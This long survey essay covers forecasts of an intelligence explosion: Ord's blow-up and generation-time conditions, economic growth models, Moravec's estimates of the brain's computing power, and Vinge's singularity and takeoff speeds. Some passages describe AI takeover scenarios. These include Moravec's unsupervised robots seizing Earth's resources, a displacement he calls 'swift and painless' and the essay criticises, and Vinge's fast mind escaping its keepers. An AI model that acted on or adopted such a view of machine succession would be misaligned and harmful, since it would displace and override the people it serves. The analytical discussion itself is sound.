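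Ray Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge in 2003. Ord reports that Kurzweil found double exponential growth, dA/dt = kA log A, the most plausible form and thought it was already visible in the historical record. The equation follows, for example, if A is the number of researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A. A is then squared at regular intervals, rather than doubled as in exponential growth. If A takes a year to go from 10 to 100, it reaches 10,000 a year later and 100 million the year after that.

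Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the technological singularity, therefore rejected a mathematical singularity. He found it hard to see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This is a weak reason for choosing the double exponential, because a finite world also rules out unlimited double-exponential growth. Seven squarings take A from 10 to 10¹²⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Both equations must fail eventually, so the choice between them has to depend on which fits better until then.

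The programmer Hal Finney, who had posted similar equations on the Extropians' mailing list, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating so many computers and people. Another member replied, in a 1999 message titled *Re: Hans Moravec*, that the more serious problem was that such exercises were attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

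### The blow-up condition

Ord's paper, dated August 2026, combines Moravec's approach with later work by economists. Many recent models start from the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, in which A measures the capability of AI and doubling A multiplies its speed of growth by 2ʳ. If r is 0, growth is linear. If r is ½, A rises with the square of time, and if r is 1, it rises exponentially. For any r above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so in this family of models all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that growth outside this family can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity.

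He replaces kAʳ with an arbitrary function f(A). Gaining a small amount of capability takes a time equal to that amount divided by the speed of growth, f(A). The total time to reach infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay positive, because A could never pass a level at which growth stopped. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A log A, it is infinite, because each squaring of A takes the same time and reaching infinity requires infinitely many squarings.

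The condition avoids part of the problem with scales that Chalmers and Hutter discussed. A logarithmic scale can make exponential growth look linear, but if a quantity passes every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Two measures of the same progress can still disagree if one of them has a maximum. If a program goes from one mistake in ten tasks to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and finally none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but the success rate only rises to 100 per cent.

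Ord argues that machines might not exceed people in every domain, even after a singularity in which computing efficiency became unlimited. Recent progress in AI has relied heavily on training with tasks whose answers a computer can check. In fields without such checks, performance might level off and leave people ahead.

### Rounds that take time

The blow-up condition still leaves out generation time, the time it takes to produce each new generation. Ord compares the feedback loop with the howl of a microphone near its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second per trip, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well enough, but training a new AI model can take months.

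Suppose capability, A, rises by f(A) once per round. With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a round takes one unit of time, A is 2 at time 1, when the continuous equation dA/dt = A² with the same starting value gives infinity. A then grows very quickly, but no choice of f makes it infinite in a finite time as long as the rounds have some minimum length.

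Ord proved that when the rounds can get shorter, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes, because infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite period. If the lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any date, so A stays finite however large the gains are. If the gains add up to a finite amount, A has a ceiling however quickly the rounds finish. If both conditions hold, all the rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level by then.

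Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, at time 2.08, a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n to the power 1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6, but the gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite at that time.

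The example proves the theorem's point about generation time, but it also shows that the word "singularity" may reveal little about a process. By time 100 the slow starter has gained only about 516 points, after more than 10²²³ rounds, and it then rises to infinity in the last 0.6 units of time. For practical purposes, the process without a singularity is the explosive one. Ord acknowledges the general difficulty that his categories depend on what happens as A or time goes to infinity, while real processes stop before then.

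He also warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. If monthly rounds multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the doubling time falls from a month to half a month, then about a week, then less than four days, and it keeps falling towards zero. But each round still takes a month, so there is never a singularity.

### Acceleration up to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips. Others take months, such as developing a better way to train models. An AI system can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

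If each round adds a fixed percentage and the rounds stop getting shorter, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at human speed. Automation then shortens the rounds, and growth is faster than exponential until they can get no shorter. After that, growth is exponential again, now at machine speed, and finally it levels off below some ceiling.

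Some invented numbers show how the second phase ends. Suppose the first round takes a year and adds 10 per cent to A, and every later round also adds 10 per cent but takes a tenth less time than the one before. Without a minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years, and A would become infinite. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that length after 24 repetitions, a little over nine years from the start, when A has grown about tenfold. From then on A triples every year, which is more than it would have grown in a decade at the original rate of 10 per cent a year, but it never becomes infinite, so there is no singularity.

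The ceiling could lie well below the best possible intelligence. It might come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from training data that lacks the knowledge people never put into words. Ord does not find the absence of a singularity reassuring, because if automation made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin's (2026) summary of their interview, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, with the emphasis on "probably".

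### Why economic models give more explosive results

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why ever more researchers seemed necessary to keep technology growing. The equation makes the speed of progress, dA/dt, proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β), where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β (beta) is positive, because ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

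To apply this to AI, the modellers suppose that machines do research as well as people, and let A measure how efficiently the software uses computers. The number of artificial researchers is then the amount of computing power times A. Substituting this for L adds λ to the exponent of A, which becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is 0.7 instead, the exponent is 0.9 and A grows roughly with the tenth power of time, which is slower than exponential growth in the long run. A small error in measuring λ or β can therefore reverse the prediction.

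In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extended the approach to a network of sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. They added an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

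Ord traces such results to the assumption that the feedback works continuously. Better software immediately counts as more researchers, who immediately produce still better software, so infinitely many rounds can fit into six years. The power-law form of the equation also contributes, because it excludes growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. If each round must take some minimum time, the singularity disappears, though the rise could still be very steep. Ord doubts that anybody working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite, so his criticism is more about how the curve ends than about whether progress would accelerate.

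The feedback loops also differ in strength and speed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a subjective estimate of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, which is about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Forethought's earlier *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranked the same loops by delay. Software has the shortest delay because it requires only training new models, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories. If both rankings are right, the loop most likely to keep accelerating also has the longest delay, so it is the least able to produce anything like Solomonoff's four years.

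The economic models also assume that more copies of a researcher can replace a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Efficiency gains add researchers, as population growth does, but only capability gains let AI take on new tasks. Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since artificial researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent, but this assumes they can already do that kind of research.

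A separate model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) supports Ord's emphasis on generation time. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits the pace, and rising difficulty can later end the acceleration. In the model, a group of companies can also cross the threshold for self-sustaining progress even if none could alone. If each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements in the company that made it and 0.4 in a rival that copies it, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

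### Telling the curves apart while they rise

Ord points out that a growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Suppose a measure of AI capability, A, grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. If this pattern continued, A would grow roughly as exp(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting value after a year and three trillion times after two, but it would never become infinite. In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, by contrast, a rising growth rate means that r is above 1 and that A becomes infinite in a finite time.

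No finite stretch of data can settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Slow growth can later become fast, and fast growth can become slow. Moravec's mixed case looks like plain Moore's law for most of its history but ends in a singularity, while Ord's example accelerates every month and never reaches one. Ord still thinks that if doubling A more than doubles its speed of growth, this is some evidence for an explosion, but he thinks existing measures of intelligence are too rough to separate cases near the boundary.

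*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to future research, at least for the model that includes economic feedback. Generation time is easier to observe, since a company knows how long it takes to train a model. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

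## Hans Moravec's estimate of when computers match the brain

Moravec's equations describe how progress speeds up once computers contribute to research. Since the 1970s, he had also worked on the question of how powerful a computer must be to do what a human brain does. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated this by comparing the retina, a well-understood part of the nervous system, with computer programs that did similar work, then scaling the result up to the whole brain. He used the falling price of computing to estimate when people could afford such a machine. He revised the figures in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

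### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is a thin sheet of about 100 million nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects light, but it also processes the image before the optic nerve carries the results to the brain. The nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten whole images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

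1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

In 1988 Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second for the brain. By 1998 he preferred to scale by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion (10¹⁴). This ratio is rough, because he described the retina only as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large.

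The method does not require knowing how a neuron works, because a program that produces the same output as the retina has done the same job, whatever happens inside the retina's cells. But the retina may be a poor sample of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others raised this and other doubts. Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. Moravec replied that the error could go either way, and in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he called his figure "a risky extrapolation".

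Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only a three-thousandth, the same reasoning would give an estimate a hundred times higher.

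### Other estimates, and the machines that reached them

Sandberg counted signals instead. He assumed that the cortex contains about 100 million columns of neurons, that each connects to one per cent of the others, and that each connection carries 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Moravec objected that such counts measure the brain's activity, when the result is what matters. Similarly, a computer adding two numbers switches far more transistors than the sum has digits.

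In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used Moravec's approach to get a lower bound of about 10¹⁴ operations per second. His upper bound of about 10¹⁷ was the computation needed to simulate every neuron individually. Ray Kurzweil later settled on 10¹⁶. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods and arrived at a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ from estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.

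| Operations per second | Estimate of the brain's power | First supercomputer to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec, 1988 | 2002 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2008 |
| 10¹⁶ | Sandberg; Kurzweil | 2011 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom, upper bound | 2018 |

The years are based on the standard speed test for supercomputers, which counts arithmetic operations rather than instructions, so the comparison is approximate. By any of these estimates, at least one machine has had the raw power of a brain since 2018. None of these machines became a general human-level intelligence when it reached the estimated power. Their owners mostly used them for scientific simulations, as Moravec had expected, so the dates do not show what the same hardware could have done with better programs.

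Robots had far less computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec wrote that vehicles from Seegrid, the robotics company he had co-founded, carried computers that did about a billion operations a second. He estimated that this gave them the brainpower of a guppy.

### The price curve and the changing date

Moravec looked for the year when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, because he did not expect anyone to spend $20 million imitating one person when millions of real people were available. The computing power that a given sum could buy rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. It doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions per second before 2030.

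The date depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Robotics programs in 1998 had about 500 million instructions per second available, and reaching Moravec's figure of 100 trillion takes 17.6 doublings. Computers would get there in 2016 if their power doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years. If the brain does a hundred times as much as Moravec thought, as Sandberg's count suggests, the date is only 7 to 13 years later.

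Moravec's predicted dates changed over time. In the 1970s, he estimated that matching the brain would take one trillion operations per second. He argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that computers could close the gap in ten years with a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but no such project took place. In 1988 he expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to match it by 2030. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of him for Wired magazine, reported that he expected robots to do every job at least as well as people by about 2040. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) also gave 2040 for human-level intelligence, and predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050.

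Moravec's 2010 date was for hardware that few people could afford, and his 2040 date was for finished robots, so the thirty years between them are not a delay in the same forecast. His date for cheap hardware stayed at about 2030 because computing prices fell faster than he had expected in 1988, which roughly offset his higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

The hardware forecasts held up well. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10 trillion operations per second, several years ahead of his 2010 date. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached that speed in 2017, and a card costing about $2,000 passed 100 trillion in 2025.

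### Whether the abilities come with the hardware

Moravec's date for the hardware is also a date for human-level machines only if somebody finds the right programs at about the same time. He was confident that this would happen, partly because he attributed AI's failures to slow computers. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, believed instead that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec pointed out that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

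Hanson, an economist, replied that Moravec had chosen his examples from fields such as chess and vision, which many researchers had avoided because they knew those fields needed fast computers. These researchers worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much knowledge was built into a program, and faster hardware might not help with those. Hanson also asked whether, if Moravec was right, it would be better to dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

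Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers produce human-level AI in year 20. If the same money went to ten researchers with supercomputers, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thus conceded that finding the programs takes work that the price curve leaves out, though he still called computing power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time.

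He expected that work to be manageable because evolution had produced human intelligence in small steps, each useful in itself, with at most about 10¹⁸ trials. Engineers could follow a similar path and look at the biological solutions when they got stuck. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom raised against Chalmers also applies here, because people could observe only a history in which evolution had produced intelligence.

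Moravec gave a rare interview in 2026, at the age of 77. He said that his 1988 forecast was more or less on track, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a report on New York magazine's profile of him. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026) reports that he also admitted a mistake about the software. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions, and had not expected neural networks to develop their abilities from data so quickly. In 1998 he had argued that more specialised designs were much better than neural networks for robots.

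*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list drafted with the help of AI models, calls the hardware prediction "remarkably accurate" but objects that Moravec's figures are for running a mind that already has its abilities. Companies now use enormous amounts of computing to train a model so that it is cheap to run afterwards. A brain working at 100 trillion operations per second for twenty years performs a total of about 6 × 10²² operations. Forecasting when machines will learn what a person learns would require a total of that kind and its price, as well as the speed of the finished system.

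### Moravec's paradox and the rising flood

Moravec emphasized computing power because of his experience with robots. He spent most of the 1970s trying to get one to cross a room, and by 1979 it succeeded three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet. Computers could already do arithmetic far better than any person then. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox: reasoning, which people find hard, is comparatively easy for machines, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are very hard for them.

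His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to develop sight and movement. Rational thinking, he argued in *The Universal Robot*, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised. He estimated that a person calculating by hand carries out less than one instruction per second, while the whole brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion. A computer that carries out a million instructions per second therefore calculates more than a million times faster than a person, but has only a hundred-millionth of the power needed to match a whole brain.

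In 1998 Moravec illustrated this with a "landscape of human competence" being flooded by rising computing power. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the highest peaks. The water had already covered the lowlands and reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. He saw no reason why any human skill would stay out of computers' reach, because they are universal machines, which can in principle carry out any computation.

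The image supports the claim that machines will surpass humans in everything only if the computing power a skill requires alone determines its height. Later developments suggest that other things matter too. Gwern observes that language models write, program and reason well but remain physically incompetent. They hold conversations, part of what Moravec placed on the highest peaks, while robots still struggle with ordinary physical tasks. Moravec had told Platt that robots able to clean bathrooms and repair cars would arrive around 2010. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes general-purpose robots that make beds and carry coffee in a care home, but in a scenario set in 2036.

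One likely reason is that the internet supplied a vast amount of text to learn from, and nothing comparable existed for handling objects. The difficulty of a skill for machines would then depend on data as well as computing power, and machines could master two skills decades apart even if both needed equally fast computers. Machines would surpass people at everything only once they had surpassed them at the skill that took longest, and that date can't be predicted from a price curve for computers.

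### Machines as heirs

Moravec welcomed the flood and proposed that people build arks, such as uploading their minds to machines. In the version Platt describes, a robot surgeon removes a patient's brain layer by layer, analysing each layer with sensors and simulating the function of every neuron in it. The patient stays conscious throughout, and at the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. As a schoolboy, Moravec had used a similar idea to argue that a machine could be human. He asked at what point the humanness would disappear if engineers replaced neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job.

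Moravec expected most machines to have no such human past. In his scenario, robots take over all work, and taxes on robot-run companies support everyone from birth. Some companies move their research into space, where there are few laws. When one of them goes bankrupt, its machines keep operating without supervision, compete with one another and improve rapidly, until they want the Earth's resources too. He did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

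Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He began with the limits of human bodies and brains. In the experiments he cites, people learned and remembered no more than about two bits a second, or only three billion bits over a hundred years of twelve-hour days. He expected people to add artificial parts to their brains and eventually replace them entirely, using machinery built atom by atom. A replacement would need to copy only those functions of each part that affect the other parts. Minsky concluded that robots would inherit the Earth but "they will be our children", and he saw little sense in speaking of "us" and "them", since people would themselves become machines.

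Calling the machines children does not justify letting them displace people. Children normally take over from parents who would die anyway, but the machines in Moravec's scenario take the planet from people who could have kept living there. When Platt suggested that this meant humanity's demise, Moravec replied that robots would be a continuation of us and would no more cause our extinction than a new generation of children does. He said they would develop from human programming and keep many human values. He added that some catastrophe would eventually destroy humanity if it refused to change.

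This is a reasonable answer to anyone who mainly wants human knowledge and values to survive, since those also change between human generations. It offers little to people who object to being displaced. When Platt asked about the rights of those who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would "get used to it". His claim about inherited values also fits badly with his own scenario, in which unsupervised competition shapes the machines long after anyone programmed them. By 2026 he had less reason to rely on programming. According to Huxiu, he accepted that people cannot fully code a neural network and so cannot expect to control it, and he thought humanity would have to make way for AI anyway.

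## Vernor Vinge and the limits of prediction

Moravec used the falling price of computing to predict when machines would match people. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, relied on the same trend, citing Moravec, but concluded that people could not predict what would happen after that date. He came to this view through a practical problem with writing stories.

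### The character cleverer than the author

The hero of Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised to the human level. Vinge once tried to write a similar story about a mind above that level. By his account, quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

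An author has to think of everything a character thinks of. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online reference work, calls this rule Vinge's Law. A novelist can spend a month on a deduction that a detective makes in a second, and can arrange the clues so that the detective is right. These tricks make a character seem faster or luckier than the author, but they don't produce an idea that the author could not have had. The author can still avoid this limit by reporting what a superhuman character achieves without explaining how.

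Vernor Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words on the idea in Omni magazine. In the central passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its entry *Singularity*, he described the creation of greater intelligences as a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge thought this already made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible, and that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

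Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) does not depict the singularity. Its characters are inside stasis fields, where no time passes, while the rest of humanity disappears from Earth. As Stewart Brand (1999) recounts in *The Singularity*, the characters later work out that innovations had taken years, then months, then days, until the record stopped. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted a real singularity within his readers' lifetimes.

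### Four routes and a date range

Vinge presented his best-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four routes:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
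- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident, but the four routes are not independent. The first three depend on better hardware, and he later added that the fourth indirectly does too.

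Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. When he annotated the essay in 2003, in *Technological Singularity*, he still thought the range reasonable. The event did not come before 2005, and 2030 is about four years away. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that machines would become self-aware only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. Supercomputers passed the usual estimates of the brain's power between 2002 and 2018 without becoming self-aware, which fits this expectation.

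Vinge called the routes that start from people "intelligence amplification", and thought they were probably much easier than AI because human brains had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and connecting nerves to silicon, which he thought would help stroke victims even at 100 bits a second. Human-computer teams were useful in chess for a short time, but programs have since become so much stronger than grandmasters that a human partner can add little.

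Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building intelligent machines, but he was not sure. One reader of a draft warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite". People carry instincts from millions of years of deadly competition, and a machine built from scratch might lack those instincts.

Vinge separated speed from quality of thought, as Hutter later did. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a person but much faster, though he expected one running a million times faster than its keepers to find a way to escape. "Strong superhumanity" means thinking better as well as faster. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. His claims about unpredictability depend mainly on strong superhumanity, because people could eventually follow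 the reasoning of a fast human mind.

### The early signs

Vinge thought the event might surprise the researchers who caused it, perhaps while they were adjusting a few parameters. But he expected to see signs beforehand. Automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, until technological unemployment finally arrived. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. In the mid-1960s he could easily find ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

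In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge added that software development could indicate whether a singularity was coming. He would bet against one if programmers kept building very large systems by deterministic engineering, but thought one likely if they turned to biological methods, whose results nobody could foresee in detail. He speculated that ten or fifteen years later, people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

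As of late 2026, Vinge's clearest success is the shift to training neural networks on data instead of writing out their behaviour step by step. These networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012, within the period he gave. Automation has also reached skilled work such as programming, but lasting mass unemployment has not followed, and Vinge had specified that workers moving to new sectors would not count. He also expected the best research organisations to stop suffering from shortages of scientists and engineers, but AI companies still compete hard for theirs. The spread of ideas is too difficult to measure to provide strong evidence either way.

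Even the signs that have appeared are weak evidence of an approaching singularity. Automation would reach skilled jobs even if AI improved gradually and never surpassed people overall. The change in software is stronger evidence because it removes an obstacle that Vinge took seriously.

### From greater intelligence to unpredictability

The inference from "more intelligent than us" to "unpredictable by us" is strongest for exact actions, such as Deep Blue's moves in Yudkowsky's 2007 example. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have proved that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a more intelligent system will take. Even if he is right, people could still predict some of them, just as a beginner at chess can often guess that a strong player will capture an undefended queen.

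When one player is stronger, the outcome of a game is easier to predict than the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for either player, the best one he could find himself. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can still make the testable prediction that Kasparov will win. As the gap between the players widens, an onlooker becomes surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

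In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to Yudkowsky. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants to get him there, plans well and knows the roads. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the same skill would make the forecast wrong. Predicting what a superhuman machine will achieve therefore depends on knowing its goals. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had built it to do so. Moravec conceded in 2026 that people who train a neural network know less about its goals.

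Chess also makes prediction look easier than it is because the rules limit what can happen. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows that it won't reach out and overturn the board. A machine acting in the world has no fixed list of legal moves. Even if everyone knew its goal, it might reach that goal by a method nobody had considered, with side effects nobody wanted.

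Some limits apply whatever a machine's goals. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather simulations, which do worse than historical averages after about ten days because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days, however intelligent the forecaster. Vinge once suggested that after a singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively check would be attainable. In 1998 he accepted that the physicist Michael Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain unattainable.

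People can forecast that a superhuman machine will succeed at a task if they know its goals, abilities and means. They can also rule out anything that physics or mathematics forbids. They can't forecast its inventions, its methods or most of its individual decisions, and if they don't know its goals, they can't say what it will do with its power. Forecasts of everyday human life alongside such a machine are among the least reliable, because they depend on its goals, inventions, methods and decisions together.

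Unpredictability is also a poor definition of the singularity. In a 1997 message to a mailing list, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom observed that under this definition the event would depend on who was predicting. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for him, however fast machines improved. Unpredictability does not show that a machine is more intelligent than people either, because a less capable system could be just as hard to predict if it searched among options that people find difficult to handle.

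Hanson made a broader objection in 1998, arguing that a mind with human powers of abstraction could understand higher minds at least in general terms. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the future. Vinge replied that he had no decisive counterargument. He still felt drawn to the strong claim but found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible, and he defended only a "mild form", in which progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than in the past. He imagined a being that people could partly understand, whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but drew on extraordinary intuition.

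The mild form is much easier to defend and fits Vinge's own practice better. His 1993 essay predicted that minds beyond the singularity would copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate much faster than speech. Nobody could have known this if, as the strong claim holds, nothing beyond the singularity can be known.

### Soft and hard takeoffs

How much people can predict also depends on how long the transition lasts. In his 2003 annotations, Vinge defined a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff as one that takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He shortened both estimates in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). A soft takeoff would take years, and people might even disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning.

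A hundred hours is just over four days. If each round of improvement requires months of training, as Ord expects for some feedback loops, not even one round would fit into a hard takeoff. The machine would have to improve some faster way, for example by rewriting the software around its model.

Vinge found reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but hardly any about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. He thought a hard takeoff could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment. The worst case was an arms race between two states, in which decades' worth of espionage might take place in the last few hours and people would surrender all control to very destructive goals. A soft takeoff would let people check their forecasts against events and revise them during the transition.

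Vinge saw intelligence amplification as a way to make a soft takeoff more likely, or at least to let human researchers keep up as events accelerated. To reduce the danger from people who had amplified intelligence but kept their old instincts, he wanted to encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and to spread the benefits as widely as possible.

### If the singularity never comes

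Vinge thought software was the most likely reason a singularity might not happen. He summed up this possibility, which he did not claim was true, in what he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a tenfold improvement in hardware added one point of effectiveness, a millionfold improvement would add only six.

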